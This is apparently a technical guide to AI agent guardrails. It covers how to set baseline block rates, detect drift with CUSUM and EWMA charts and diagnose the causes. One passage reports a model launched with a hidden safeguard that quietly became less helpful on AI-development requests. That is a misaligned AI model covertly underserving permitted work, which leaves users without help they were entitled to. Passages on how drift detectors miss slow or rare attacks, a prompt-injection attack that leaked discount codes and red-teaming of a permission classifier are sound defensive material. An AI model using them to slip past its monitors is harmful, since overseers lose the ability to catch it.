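The company needs people to read some of the traffic to find out what the 3.0% consists of. Estimating a guardrail's error rates requires examples with known correct answers, or a sample that people have judged independently. Pal and colleagues stress that block rates and disagreements between two versions of a guardrail are not estimates of its error rates.

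Staff at the broadband company read 100 randomly chosen blocked requests and find that 70 were correctly blocked, so precision is about 70%, or roughly 60% to 80% allowing for sampling error. At that precision, an estimated 117 of the 390 blocks were false, which puts the false-block rate at about 0.9%. The guardrail therefore meets Bhavsar's ceiling even though its block rate is above 2%.

They also read 300 randomly chosen requests from the 12,610 that the guardrail allowed, and find 3 that it should have blocked. If the same proportion holds for all the allowed requests, the guardrail missed about 126, and its detection rate was about 68%. Because this estimate depends on just three requests, the number of misses could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to 365, and the detection rate anywhere from about 92% to 43%. The company would have to read far more allowed requests to narrow these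 ranges.

A second language model can reduce how much people have to read. At Uber, a stronger model judges recorded interactions without seeing what the guardrail decided. People then review the cases where the model and the guardrail disagree, along with a sample of those where they agree. The sample is needed because two language models often miss the same things, as Yang found, and those shared mistakes don't show up as disagreements.

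The company can now record its baseline. The level is 3.0% of user requests, and the four weekly rates range from 2.7% to 3.3%. The record includes the dates, the guardrail version, the exclusions, the rates for each user group and the results of the review. It also has an expiry condition, such as three months or the first change to the agent's model, tools, policy or audience, whichever comes first. (Four weekly rates give only a rough idea of ordinary variation, and the methods for setting alarm limits come in the next section.)

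### How many requests are enough

The number of requests matters as well as the number of weeks. For a block rate p and a margin of error m, the required number at 95% confidence is about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

Measuring a rate of 1% to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 9,500 requests, and halving that margin takes four times as many. The online shop from the first section, with 1,000 requests a week, would need more than nine weeks to receive 9,500. A busy agent might receive them in one morning, but that sample would include no evenings or weekends.

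An agent that handles few requests may have no blocks. If it handles 1,000 requests without a block, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, because an agent with that rate would have a 5% chance of getting no blocks in 1,000 requests. The upper limit after n requests without a block is about 3/n. After 100 requests, it is about 3%, so a new agent with no blocks could well have the same rate as the broadband agent.

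Both calculations assume that requests are independent, but blocks usually cluster in certain sessions. The usual correction multiplies the required number of requests by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of requests per session and ρ is the correlation between requests in the same session. With five requests per session and a correlation of 0.2, the required number rises from 9,500 to about 17,000. A user like the one in week 3 would make the clustering much worse.

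### Borrowing from similar agents

A new or rarely used agent may need months to collect enough requests for its own baseline. Pillar Security's *Missing Agent-Specific Anomaly Detection* recommends baselines for classes of agents as well as for individual ones. An operator can combine the two with partial pooling, a statistical method that gives the class baseline a lot of weight at first and less as the agent collects its own data.

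Suppose the broadband company launches an agent for small businesses. In its first week, the guardrail blocks 2 of 200 requests, or 1%. The company's other support agents have an average block rate of 4%, and their rates vary with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The company can treat this past experience as if it were a number of extra requests, K, where

K = m(1 − m) / v − 1

Here m is the similar agents' average rate and v is the variance between their rates, the square of the standard deviation. In this case K is about 95. The combined estimate adds these 95 imaginary requests, 4% of them blocked, to the new agent's 200 real ones:

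(2 + 95 × 0.04) / (200 + 95) ≈ 2.0%

The first combined estimate is therefore 2.0%, between the new agent's 1% and the others' 4%. If the new agent's block rate is still 1% after 2,000 requests, the combined estimate falls to about 1.1%, because the other agents' data then hardly affects it.

How much to borrow from similar agents depends on how much their rates differ. If their rates had a standard deviation of only half a percentage point, K would be about 1,535 and the first estimate would be about 3.7%, because when every similar agent is close to 4%, a rate of 1% over 200 requests is more likely to be luck. With only a handful of agents, however, the variance is uncertain, and some of the differences between their rates will be due to chance.

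The method works only if the agents are similar in purpose, users, tools and guardrail. The company could learn little about its business customers from a coding agent's rate. A company without suitable agents can use its prediction from before launch in place of m, with a large v to reflect how unsure it is.

### Baselines learned during a fault or an attack

The main objection to a baseline is that it can make a fault look normal. According to *Anomaly Detection Baseline*, an entry in a catalog of design patterns, a baseline set during poor performance will tolerate degradation. If the broadband agent's guardrail had wrongly blocked every message containing a postcode since launch, the block rate would be steady and the chart would give no warning. The same could happen if an attacker had been getting past the guardrail from the first day.

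Reading blocked requests works well against the first problem. If a faulty rule causes a fifth of all blocks, a random sample of 100 will contain about 20 of them, and staff will almost certainly notice. They are much less likely to notice a rare attack that the guardrail allows. If 1 in 1,000 allowed requests belongs to such an attack, a random sample of 300 allowed requests has a 26% chance of including any.

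To look for missed attacks, the company can plant test cases, which are requests whose correct outcome it already knows. It writes 50 forbidden requests and 50 harmless ones that look suspicious, and sends them all through the guardrail every week. It sends them from a marked account so that it can leave them out of the block rate. If the guardrail usually blocks 45 of the forbidden requests but one week blocks only 30, the guardrail has probably become worse, regardless of any change in what customers are doing.

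*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends a similar routine for updates to language models. The operator decides in advance which results are unacceptable, groups the test cases by risk, runs each one several times because the results can vary, and records the results with the prompt and model versions. Uber tests guardrail updates on three sets of cases: clear examples that a new version should never get wrong, attacks and difficult cases, and examples from live traffic. A new version has to do well enough on all three.

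Planted cases cover only the attacks that somebody thought of. At the broadband company, the estimated detection rate was 90% from planted cases but 68% from the sample of live traffic. The gap could be due to chance, since staff found only three missed requests, but customers may also be making kinds of forbidden requests that the test set lacks. Staff should add the three requests to the test set and look for others like them.

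Comparing the rate with similar agents is of limited help if they all use the same guardrail, because they may share its faults. Partial pooling would then pull the new agent's baseline towards the same wrong value. The prediction made before launch is a more independent check, but it would not reveal a fault that keeps the block rate within the predicted range.

So the objection holds for baselines that consist only of a block rate. Review and planted cases answer much of it, but an unknown attack that is rare enough can still get past both. When staff find a fault, they can repair the guardrail, replay the recorded traffic and use the result as a provisional baseline instead of waiting another four weeks.

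### When to start a new baseline

A company should start a new baseline when it changes the agent's model, tools, policy or audience, or the guardrail itself. DataRobot notes that new write access or broader data permissions can change an agent's risk profile even if the model and prompt stay the same. STIG Viewer (2024) reproduces a similar, older US military security rule for network intrusion detection systems, under which administrators should rebuild baselines periodically and when they expect traffic patterns to change significantly.

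The company can often measure the effect of a change directly. If it replaces the guardrail, it can run the old and new versions on the same requests for a week. If the old one blocks 3.0% and the new one would block 4.1%, users can't have caused the difference. If it replaces the agent's language model, it can randomly assign sessions to the old and new models and compare their block rates. A change of audience is harder to test. When the broadband company opens its agent to business customers, it should keep the old baseline for existing customers and start a separate one for the new group.

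An agent's behavior can also change gradually, with no single event that would justify starting the baseline again. AWS recommends rolling baselines, which regularly drop old data and add new data. It suggests weekly windows for agents that developers are still changing and monthly or longer windows for stable agents. AWS warns that a company that never updates its baseline will eventually flag every day as abnormal.

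However, a rolling baseline can absorb a problem that grows slowly. If the broadband agent's block rate rises by 0.1 percentage points a week, it will double from 3% to 6% in 30 weeks, although no week differs much from the one before. The company should therefore also keep its first reviewed baseline and compare new data with both.

Starting a new baseline can also make it easy to dismiss a warning sign. If the block rate jumps after a new tool goes live, someone may call the higher rate normal because the agent has changed. The tool may explain the increase, but it may also have opened a new route for attacks. The company should read a fresh sample of blocked and allowed requests before it accepts the new rate, and keep the old baseline on the chart.

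## How to detect sustained drift from the baseline

Suppose an agent handles 2,000 requests a day and has a baseline block rate of 5%, so its guardrail normally blocks about 100 of them. A one-day rise to 140 blocks is a spike, while a lasting rise in the average to 110 a day is drift. Over a month, the drift adds about 300 blocks and the spike only 40, but the drift is much harder to notice because 110 blocks would be unremarkable on any single day.

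Averaging over ten days makes the drift visible, because it reduces the random variation to about a third. But it also hides the spike, which raises the ten-day average only from 5% to 5.2%. An operator therefore needs one detector that checks each day separately and another that combines evidence from many days. Factories have used both kinds for decades to monitor defects.

### The control chart for a proportion

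A control chart plots a measurement over time between an upper and a lower limit. The basic version is called a Shewhart chart after the statistician Walter Shewhart. If p is the baseline rate and n is the number of requests that day, the limits for a proportion are

p ± 3√(p(1 − p)/n)

The square root is the standard deviation of the daily rate, σ, if every request has the same independent chance of being blocked. For this agent, σ is about 0.49 percentage points, so the limits are about 3.5% and 6.5%. If nothing has changed, the rate falls outside them on about one day in 370. The spike of 140 blocks, or 7%, crosses the upper limit immediately.

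If the rate rises to 5.5% and stays there, the chance of crossing the upper limit is only about 3% a day, so an alarm takes about 34 days on average. The wait is 23 days or less half of the time, but more than 11 weeks one time in ten.

An operator could add a rule that raises an alarm after seven days in a row on the same side of the baseline. This would detect the rise in about two weeks. But an unchanged agent would trigger the rule by chance about every 127 days, roughly three times as often as it would cross the limits. *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, from an online statistics textbook, warns against relying on such rules because of such false alarms and recommends charts that accumulate evidence instead.

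### The cumulative sum

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of how far the daily rates have been above the baseline. First, the operator converts each day's rate into standard deviations from the baseline:

yᵢ = (rate on day i − p) / σ

The running total for day i is then

Cᵢ = max(0, Cᵢ₋₁ + yᵢ − k)

The chart raises an alarm when C exceeds a threshold h. Every day, the chart subtracts a constant allowance k so that small random excesses don't build up. C can't go below zero, so a long quiet period doesn't delay detecting a later rise. A second total, Dᵢ = max(0, Dᵢ₋₁ − yᵢ − k), detects falls in the same way. Operators should use both, since a falling block rate may mean that the guardrail has stopped working.

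The standard settings are k = 0.5 and h = 5. For this agent, σ is about 9.75 blocks a day, so the chart adds up the daily blocks above 105 and raises an alarm when the total exceeds 49 (both figures rounded). In the following invented series, the underlying rate rises from 5% to 5.5% on day 5.

| Day | Blocks | Rate | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | 4.9% | 0 |
| 2 | 108 | 5.4% | 3 |
| 3 | 94 | 4.7% | 0 |
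| 4 | 103 | 5.2% | 0 |
| 5 | 112 | 5.6% | 7 |
| 6 | 104 | 5.2% | 6 |
| 7 | 119 | 6.0% | 20 |
| 8 | 107 | 5.4% | 22 |
| 9 | 98 | 4.9% | 15 |
| 10 | 121 | 6.1% | 31 |
| 11 | 109 | 5.5% | 35 |
| 12 | 113 | 5.7% | 43 |
| 13 | 101 | 5.1% | 39 |
| 14 | 116 | 5.8% | 50 |

The alarm came on day 14, the tenth day of the higher rate. No day's rate came close to the control chart's upper limit of 6.5%, and on two of the ten days the rate was below the baseline or within 0.1 percentage points of it.

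The chart also gives an estimate of the new rate. The total has been above zero for ten days, and dividing it by ten gives 5 blocks a day. Adding that to the 105 gives 110 blocks, or 5.5%. This estimate is exact because the ten days were chosen to average 110. In general, both the estimate and the apparent start date of the rise can be some way off. In the textbook chapter's example, the average rises from 50 to about 56.5 at the eighth value, but the running total had by chance been above zero since the second value, and the estimated new average was 55.19.

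### The exponentially weighted moving average

The exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, smooths the daily rates instead of adding them up. If xᵢ is the rate on day i, the smoothed value is

zᵢ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)zᵢ₋₁

starting from the baseline. With λ = 0.2, today's rate has a weight of 20%, yesterday's 16%, and the day before that 12.8%. The chart raises an alarm when z goes outside

p ± Lσ√(λ/(2 − λ) × [1 − (1 − λ)²ⁱ])

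The part in square brackets makes the limits narrower in the first few days and is close to 1 after about two weeks. With λ = 0.2 and L = 2.938, the agent's limits settle at about 4.5% and 5.5%.

On day 14 of the series above, the smoothed rate is 5.46%, just below the upper limit of 5.48%. The EWMA would signal on day 15, one day after the CUSUM, if that day had at least 111 blocks. In the textbook's example, the EWMA signals two values before the CUSUM. In a series of 16 values in Montana State University's *9.7 Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts*, both signal on the last value. These differences are mostly luck, because the two methods are about equally fast on average.

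The choice between them is largely a matter of convenience. The EWMA is easier to explain to colleagues because its value is a recent average block rate. According to the university's notes, it is also fairly insensitive to whether the data follow a normal distribution, which helps when daily counts are small. The notes also warn against adding a rule about runs of days to an EWMA chart, because each smoothed value contains most of the previous one, so long runs are common even when nothing has changed.

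### Speed and false alarms

The usual measure of a detector is its average run length, which SAS, a maker of statistical software, defines as the expected number of samples before an alarm. It should be long while the block rate is unchanged, because any alarm during that time is false, and short once the rate has shifted. The table lists run lengths from the textbook chapter, with the shifts converted into block rates for the agent that makes 2,000 requests a day.

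| Shift | New block rate | Control chart | CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) | EWMA (λ = 0.2) | EWMA (λ = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 370 days | 465 | 465 | 370 |
| 0.5σ | 5.2% | 155 | 38 | 40 | 58 |
| 1σ | 5.5% | 44 | 10.4 | 10.4 | 12.7 |
| 2σ | 6.0% | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| 3σ | 6.5% | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The rise from 5% to 5.5% is 1.03σ, so the ten days in the invented series agree with the published average of 10.4. The control chart's 34 days are fewer than the table's 44 mainly because a block rate varies more from day to day as it rises, while the table assumes constant variation. According to JMP's *Interpret a Two Sided CUSUM Chart*, Lucas found in 1976 that a CUSUM detects a 1σ shift about four times as fast as a Shewhart chart, which matches the ratio in the table.

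Raising the threshold h reduces false alarms a lot and delays detection only a little. In SAS's tables for k = 0.5, a threshold of 4 gives a false alarm every 168 days and detects a 1σ shift in 8.4 days. A threshold of 6 gives a false alarm every 1,277 days and detects the same shift in 12.4 days. Few operators would mind waiting four more days to detect a half-point rise, though they might if each additional blocked request involved a stolen password.

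These are averages, and the wait before a false alarm varies widely. SigmaXL, which sells statistical software, simulated a CUSUM on unchanged data and found a median of 255 samples before the first false alarm. So an alarm in the first few months doesn't prove that the settings are bad.

The allowance k determines which shifts the chart detects fastest. *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) recommends setting k to half the size of the shift that matters. No other chart with the same false-alarm rate detects that shift faster on average. In SAS's tables, a chart with k = 0.25 and h = 8 detects a 0.5σ shift in 29 days and a 2σ shift in 5.2 days. With k = 1 and h = 2.5, the false-alarm rate is almost the same, but the 0.5σ shift takes 68 days to detect and the 2σ shift takes 3.3 days. Before choosing k, an operator therefore has to decide what size of rise is worth investigating.

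The CUSUM detects large shifts slightly more slowly than the control chart, so many factories run both. At worst, the combination gives a false alarm every 206 days. Widening the control chart's limits from 3σ to 3.5σ lengthens this to about 380 days, and the chart still catches the one-day spike to 7%. That spike doesn't trigger a CUSUM alarm, but it adds 35 blocks to the CUSUM's total, which takes about a week of ordinary days to return to zero. During that week, a much smaller rise than usual can trigger an alarm. If staff have already explained the spike, they can remove that day from the total.

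Operators can also make a CUSUM more sensitive after a repair, when the fault may still be there, by starting the total at half the threshold instead of zero. According to the textbook chapter, a 1σ shift is then detected in 6.4 days on average instead of 10.4, while the time between false alarms falls only from 465 to 430 days.

### Cycles and changing volume

The formula for σ assumes that every request has the same chance of being blocked. Suppose the agent's 5% is an average of 4.6% on weekdays and 6% at weekends, as can happen when more anonymous visitors use it at weekends. On an average weekend, the running total climbs to 30 blocks by Sunday evening, more than halfway to an alarm, although nothing has changed. It then falls back to zero by Wednesday. The chart also detects weekday changes poorly. If the weekday rate rose from 4.6% to 5.1% and stayed there, the guardrail would block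 about 102 requests each weekday, still below the 105 at which the total starts to grow.

The remedy is to compare each day with the usual rate for that kind of day, which is 4.6% on weekdays and 6% at weekends. An operator could instead set an expected rate for each of the 168 hours in a week. But at 2,000 requests a day, a four-week baseline contains only about 330 requests for each of those hours, so the expected rates would be uncertain by more than a percentage point in either direction.

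The control chart's limits should change with the day's number of requests, n, because σ depends on n. They should be about 2.1% and 7.9% on a public holiday with 500 requests, and 4.3% and 5.7% on a day with 8,000. Someone who uses the limits for 2,000 requests every day will get false alarms on quiet days and miss real changes on busy ones. The σ used in the CUSUM should also be calculated from each day's number of requests.

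When an agent makes few requests, its operator can't detect small changes in the block rate quickly, whichever chart they choose. Detecting a rise from 5% to 5.5% takes about 20,000 requests, which is about ten days at 2,000 requests a day or 100 days at 200 a day. Even at 200 requests a day, the operator could still detect a doubling from 5% to 10% within a few days.

A control chart can miss falls in the block rate when an agent makes few requests. With a 5% baseline and fewer than 171 requests a day, the chart's lower limit is below zero. Since the block rate can't be negative, the chart would never raise an alarm for a fall, even if the guardrail stopped working completely. A CUSUM for falls would detect this, because it adds up the shortfall from each day without blocks.

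### Blocks that come in clusters

The formula also assumes that requests are independent, but agents retry and attackers keep trying. Suppose the first blocked request is always followed by three more blocked attempts, so blocks come in fours. The agent still averages 100 blocks a day, but they now come from about 25 separate events, and the standard deviation of the daily count doubles from about 10 to about 20. The control chart's limits, which are based on a standard deviation of 10, would then produce a false alarm about once a week instead of once a year.

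Statisticians call this excess variation overdispersion. *Chapter 14 Prime Charts for Count Data with Very Large Subgroups* gives the example of the weekly share of emergency patients seen within four hours at British hospitals. Each week has about 280,000 patients, so the formula gives narrow limits of roughly 95.2% and 95.4%. By the chapter's figures, 16 of the 20 weeks fall outside them. Hospitals have good and bad weeks for many reasons, so limits that count 80% of weeks as abnormal are wrong.

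Laney, in *P-Charts and U-Charts Work (But Only Sometimes)*, proposes measuring the excess variation and widening the limits to match. The calculation has four steps:

1. For each day in the baseline, calculate zᵢ = (pᵢ − p) / σᵢ, where pᵢ is that day's rate and σᵢ is the standard deviation for that day's volume.
2. Take the absolute difference between each z and the one before it.
3. Average these differences and divide by 1.128. Call the result σ_z.
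4. Set the limits at p ± 3σᵢσ_z.

If the formula for σ is right, σ_z is about 1 and the limits hardly change. For the hospital data, σ_z is about 10.6, which moves the limits to roughly 94.0% and 96.6%, and all 20 weeks fall inside them. For the agent whose blocks come in fours, σ_z is about 2 and the limits become 2% and 8%.

The same factor works for a CUSUM. With the adjustments for cycles and volume, each day's value becomes

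yᵢ = (pᵢ − eᵢ) / (σᵢσ_z)

where eᵢ is the expected rate for that kind of day. The adjustment for cycles has to come first, because otherwise the jumps between weekdays and weekends inflate σ_z.

The correction makes detection slower. With σ_z = 2, a rise from 5% to 5.5% is only about half a standard deviation, so the CUSUM takes about 38 days to detect it instead of 10. The delay comes from the data, not the method, because 100 blocks from 25 events contain less information than 100 independent blocks. The correction also relies on differences between neighboring days, so it underestimates variation that builds up over weeks, for instance if an attacker is active for ten days at a time.

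More seriously, wider limits can hide the cause of the variation. If a few attackers or a badly written retry loop produce most of the blocks, the correction includes them in the normal range and the chart stops raising alarms about them. Counting sessions or users instead of blocks avoids part of this problem. For example, if an operator charts the share of sessions with at least one block, a session with 40 blocks counts the same as a session with one. A single persistent attacker then has almost no effect on the chart, and a rise means that more people are being blocked.

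The session chart doesn't show changes within sessions, such as a new model retrying blocked actions more often, so the request chart is worth keeping too.

### Errors in the baseline

The published run lengths are calculated for a known baseline, but in practice the operator has to estimate it. Four weeks of data from the example agent give 56,000 requests, and the estimated rate has a standard error of about 0.09 percentage points. If the true rate is 5% and the estimate is 0.12 points too low, the CUSUM will score every ordinary day 0.12 points too high. In SAS's tables, a shift of this size, about 0.25σ, cuts the average time between alarms from 465 days to 139. With four weeks of data, an error at least this large in either direction happens about one time in five.

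Estimating the variation causes a similar problem. *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* simulated a common way of estimating σ from 25 small samples. The estimate was too low half the time, and more than 10% too low in one case in ten. An estimate that is too low makes the limits too narrow. To correct for this, the chapter repeatedly resamples the baseline data and chooses limits wide enough to keep false alarms at the intended level with 90% probability. In an example with 100 baseline values, this increases the EWMA's L from 2.938 to 3.384. The chart still detected a 1σ shift at the ninth value with the wider limits, though only one simulated series was tested.

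A longer baseline also helps, but the agent may change while the operator collects it. For most agents, it is probably simpler to use a threshold of 6 instead of 5 for the first few months and update the limits once there is more data.

### Fixed references and adaptive bands

The charts above compare new data with a fixed baseline, but many monitoring products learn the expected range from recent data. AWS's *Using CloudWatch anomaly detection* describes one that trains a model on up to two weeks of a metric's history. The model accounts for hourly, daily and weekly patterns as well as longer trends, and produces a band of expected values. The operator chooses the width of the band and whether to raise an alarm when the metric is above it, below it or either. The tool can also apply the band to the result of a simple calculation, such as blocks divided by requests.

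AWS recommends this tool for monitoring agents and expects it to raise fewer false alarms than static thresholds. That is plausible for an agent with strong daily and weekly cycles, because a single threshold would have to allow for both Sunday night and Monday morning activity. But AWS doesn't give figures for agents, and a fixed baseline with separate expected rates for weekdays and weekends also prevents some of these false alarms.

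Like a rolling baseline, an adaptive band can absorb slow drift. According to AWS's documentation, CloudWatch retrains the model when a metric's values evolve over time or change suddenly. Suppose the agent's block rate starts at 5% and rises by 0.02 percentage points a day, and the band is centered on the average of the previous 14 days, which is cruder than CloudWatch's model. That average lags the current rate by only 0.15 points, so the drift alone will never push the rate out of a band that extends 1.5 points on each side. After 100 days, the block rate is 7% and the band has moved up with it. A CUSUM with a fixed 5% baseline would raise an alarm after about four weeks, when the rate had reached about 5.6%.

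A small, sudden rise can go undetected in the same way. If the rate jumps to 5.5%, it has at most a 34% chance of rising above a 3σ band within 14 days. After those 14 days, all the training data comes from the higher rate, and 5.5% has become the new baseline. AWS doesn't report how CloudWatch performs in these cases, so this is an inference from how adaptive bands work.

Operators can tell CloudWatch to exclude certain periods from training, such as a deployment or a known attack, but they can't exclude a drift that nobody has noticed. CloudWatch also can't model one-time events like Black Friday because it uses no more than two weeks of data, according to an article on AWS's operations blog. A shop's agent would probably set off an alarm every Black Friday.

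Both the adaptive band and the CUSUM are therefore worth keeping. The band can check the block rate every hour and catch sudden changes in a pattern that would be tedious to describe by hand. The CUSUM can check the daily rate against the last baseline that staff reviewed, which only a person should be able to change. If the CUSUM raises an alarm and the band does not, the change was probably too slow or too small for the band to detect. The operator then has to find out what caused the change before accepting the new rate.

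### Alarms across many agents

At the standard settings, one chart raises a false alarm about every 465 days, which is manageable. A company with 40 agents and five guardrail rules for each has 200 charts, which together produce about three false alarms a week. With 200 independent ordinary control charts, the chance of at least one false alarm on a given day is about 42%.

The easiest way to reduce false alarms is to raise the threshold, h. Each additional point makes false alarms about 2.7 times rarer but delays detection of a 1σ shift by about two days. The last row of the table extrapolates this pattern beyond SAS's published figures.

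| Threshold h | False alarms a year from 200 charts | Days to find a 1σ shift |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 435 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 157 | 10.4 |
| 6 | 57 | 12.4 |
| 8 | about 8 | about 16 |

Suppose ten of the charts have a real shift in a given year and the CUSUM detects them all. With a threshold of 5, only 10 of 167 alarms (6%) would be real, compared with more than half with a threshold of 8. This is the base-rate problem again, and Axelsson's warning that staff learn to ignore a detector with mostly false alarms applies to drift charts as much as to guardrails.

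The threshold can vary by chart. The company could use 4 for the ten charts where late detection would be most dangerous, such as those for agents that can move money, and 8 for the other 190. It would then get about 29 false alarms a year, 22 of them from those ten charts. It could also have fewer charts, for instance one per agent, and look at individual rules only after an alarm, but a fault in a rarely used rule would then take longer to detect.

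The charts won't be independent, because many agents share a guardrail. An update that makes the guardrail stricter could set off 30 charts in the same week, and the company would waste a lot of time if it treated these as 30 separate incidents. A chart of the combined block rate for all agents that share a guardrail would probably detect such a change sooner than the individual charts, since it covers far more requests and has a smaller σ.

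### Testing the charts on an agent's own traffic

The run lengths in this section come from calculations or simulations that assume each value is independent of the others. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of these charts on guardrail block rates. Research on monitoring agents has mostly tested other things. For instance, Abbasi and colleagues' detectors check whether a single session has been hijacked, and the simulation in *Recursive Governance* compared thresholds for agents' behavior in general. The CUSUM's advantage for small lasting shifts should carry over to block rates, because it comes from combining many days of evidence, but it is unknown whether the advantage is fourfold on real traffic.

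An operator can test the charts on the agent's own logs. Suppose it has 12 weeks of records that staff have reviewed and found normal. It first runs each chart on the unchanged records and counts the alarms, all of which are false. Then it marks a random 0.53% of allowed requests as blocked from some day onwards, which raises the blocked rate from 5% to 5.5%, and measures how long each chart takes to detect the rise. It repeats this with many different starting days. Because the records contain the agent's real cycles and clusters, the results should predict the charts' performance better than the published tables do.

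Twelve weeks of data are too few to check whether a chart gives a false alarm only once every 465 days. The company can join the weeks in random order to create longer series, but these will contain only the kinds of events that happened during the 12 weeks. The artificial rise is easier to detect than many real ones because it spreads the additional blocks evenly over all users. To imitate a few persistent attackers, the company should instead add whole sessions full of blocks and measure how much longer the charts take to detect the rise.

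## How to tell whether a deviation is harmful

A drift alarm shows that the block rate has changed, but not why. The cause may be the traffic, the guardrail, the agent or the counting, and a change in any of them can raise or lower the rate.

| What changed | A rise can mean | A fall can mean |
|---|---|---|
| The traffic | More attacks, one persistent user, or new customers whose ordinary requests look suspicious | Fewer attacks, attackers who have found wording the guardrail misses, or users who have left or moved to an unguarded tool |
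| The guardrail | A stricter threshold, a new rule or a faulty update | A repaired rule, a looser threshold, or a check that has stopped running |
| The agent | A new model or tool that leads to riskier actions or more retries | A model that chooses safer actions, or declines more requests itself |
| The counting | Blocks that used to be invisible, or technical failures that the log now lists as blocks | Blocks that go to a different log, or to none |

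A fall in blocked activity is easier to misread than a rise because people tend to welcome it. On October 27, 2026, Cloudflare's *Issues with AI Security for Apps* (2026) reported that the product was intermittently failing to detect unsafe topics. A customer's chart could have shown fewer blocks during those failures even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

Users can also avoid the guardrail. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. If developers switch to that mode because of false blocks, their team's block rate may fall while its risk rises. Plotting the number of checked requests next to the block rate helps reveal this, because that number would fall too.

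A deviation can also have two causes at once. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a hidden safeguard that made the model less helpful with requests about developing advanced language models, without telling the user. After protests, the company said that these requests would visibly fall back to another model, according to the announcement quoted by Simon Willison. Anyone counting fallbacks would see a rise even if users sent the same requests. Leodex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash* reports that Anthropic also expected more false positives, because visible safeguards are easier to get around and the classifier has to cover more. Most customers probably noticed neither effect, since Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the restrictions don't affect the vast majority of coding and machine-learning work.

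### Logs and version changes

In an invented example, a hotel chain's public agent handles 14,000 requests a week and has a baseline block rate of 5%, or 700 blocks. One week the rate rises to 8%, or 1,120 blocks. The quickest check is whether the system still counts blocks in the same way.

The number of blocks an operator counts can change even when the agent's behavior doesn't. According to Redpanda's *Review Blocked Requests*, the documentation for a gateway between agents and models, the audit log names the guardrail responsible for each block when the gateway runs the guardrail itself, but doesn't attribute the block to the guardrail when Amazon's Bedrock service runs it. An operator who moved to Bedrock and kept counting from that log would therefore count fewer blocks.

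Technical failures cause similar confusion. If Redpanda's gateway can't complete a guardrail check, it rejects the request with an error, even though no rule has matched. AssemblyAI's *Pre-recorded STT requests that include Content Moderation failing* (2026) describes a configuration change that made every pre-recorded transcription job using its content-safety feature fail for almost two hours. Counting those failures as blocks would give a block rate of 100%, while leaving them out would show no blocks.

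Once staff have ruled out counting as the cause of the deviation, they should list recent changes to the guardrail and the agent, including those made outside the company. For example, Anthropic added several default blocks in version 2.1.257 of Claude Code, including one on requests for credentials from a cloud provider's metadata service, so a team could see more denials just from updating the software.

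At the hotel chain, the agent's model, its tools and the method of counting blocks have not changed, but the guardrail's vendor updated the rule for personal data on Monday. The update could explain the extra blocks, but an attack could also have started that week. To separate the two effects, staff replay the week's requests through the old version, which blocks 870 of them. The update therefore accounts for 250 of the 420 extra blocks, and a change in traffic accounts for the other 170.

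### Breakdown by rule, user and tool

The breakdown by rule agrees with the replay:

| Rule | Usual week | This week | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 150 | 400 | +250 |
| Prompt injection | 200 | 360 | +160 |
| All others | 350 | 360 | +10 |

The blocks for personal data come from several hundred guests, which would be unusual for an attack. The 160 extra blocks for prompt injection all come from three new accounts. No single tool stands out, so a fault in one of the agent's connections is unlikely.

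A breakdown of the blocks narrows the search, but someone still has to read the blocked messages to tell whether the blocks were correct. For example, three accounts with 160 blocks could belong to attackers, or to travel agents whose booking software adds odd instructions to every message.

### Reviewed samples

When the hotel chain set its baseline, staff read 200 randomly chosen blocks and judged 140 of them correct, a precision of 70%. They now read 200 of this week's blocks and judge 120 correct, or 60%. The estimated number of extra correct blocks is

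1,120 × 0.60 − 700 × 0.70 = 182

About 182 of the 420 extra blocks, or 43%, were correct. Precision has fallen by only ten percentage points, but the estimated number of false blocks has more than doubled, from 210 to 448. Because the samples are small, the estimate of 182 has a margin of error of about 88, so the correct share could be anywhere from 22% to 64%.

Staff get a clearer answer by reading the blocks the first two checks singled out. Of the 250 requests that only the new version blocked, they read 100 and find 94 false blocks, mostly triggered by guests typing a passport number to check in. They also read all 160 blocks from the three accounts and find 152 correct. That makes about 167 extra correct blocks (about 15 of the 250, plus the 152), close to the first estimate.

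Some blocks may remain undecided even after review. Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that Anthropic couldn't determine whether some of the research it had stopped was legitimate, because the same biology can lead to vaccines or to dangerous pathogens. Reviewers need an "undetermined" category for such cases, and precision can then only be reported as a range, as with Snowflake's unresolved sessions.

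The hotel's staff also need to read allowed requests. The guardrail allowed 30 requests from the three accounts, and the agent gave away a staff discount code in response to two of them. A random sample of 300 allowed requests would very probably have included neither.

### Planted cases

The chain also sends planted cases through the guardrail every week, and their results don't depend on what guests are doing. The guardrail still blocks 45 of the 50 forbidden cases, as it did before the update. Of the 50 harmless cases, it now blocks 9 instead of 2, and the 7 new ones all contain identity numbers. The update therefore made the guardrail block more harmless requests, with no sign that it catches more forbidden ones.

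A clear drop in the number of forbidden cases blocked would have been harmful even if the block rate on live traffic had stayed at 5%.

Comparing the results case by case is useful because a total can improve even when some cases get worse. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked Claude Code's auto mode before and after Anthropic strengthened its classifier. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all of Apollo's attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that 7% isn't the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

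When people approve an agent's actions, the timing of planted cases matters too. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A company that planted all its cases early in a session would overestimate how often its reviewers reject dangerous commands.

### The verdict

The hotel chain had two unrelated problems in the same week. The update wrongly blocked about 235 requests and correctly blocked about 15 more, so the chain should return to the old rule until the vendor repairs the new one. The guardrail stopped most of the attack from the three accounts, and those blocks are a sign that it was working. The two leaked discount codes did more damage than any of the blocks. Staff should cancel the codes, suspend the accounts and add the attack's successful wording to the planted cases.

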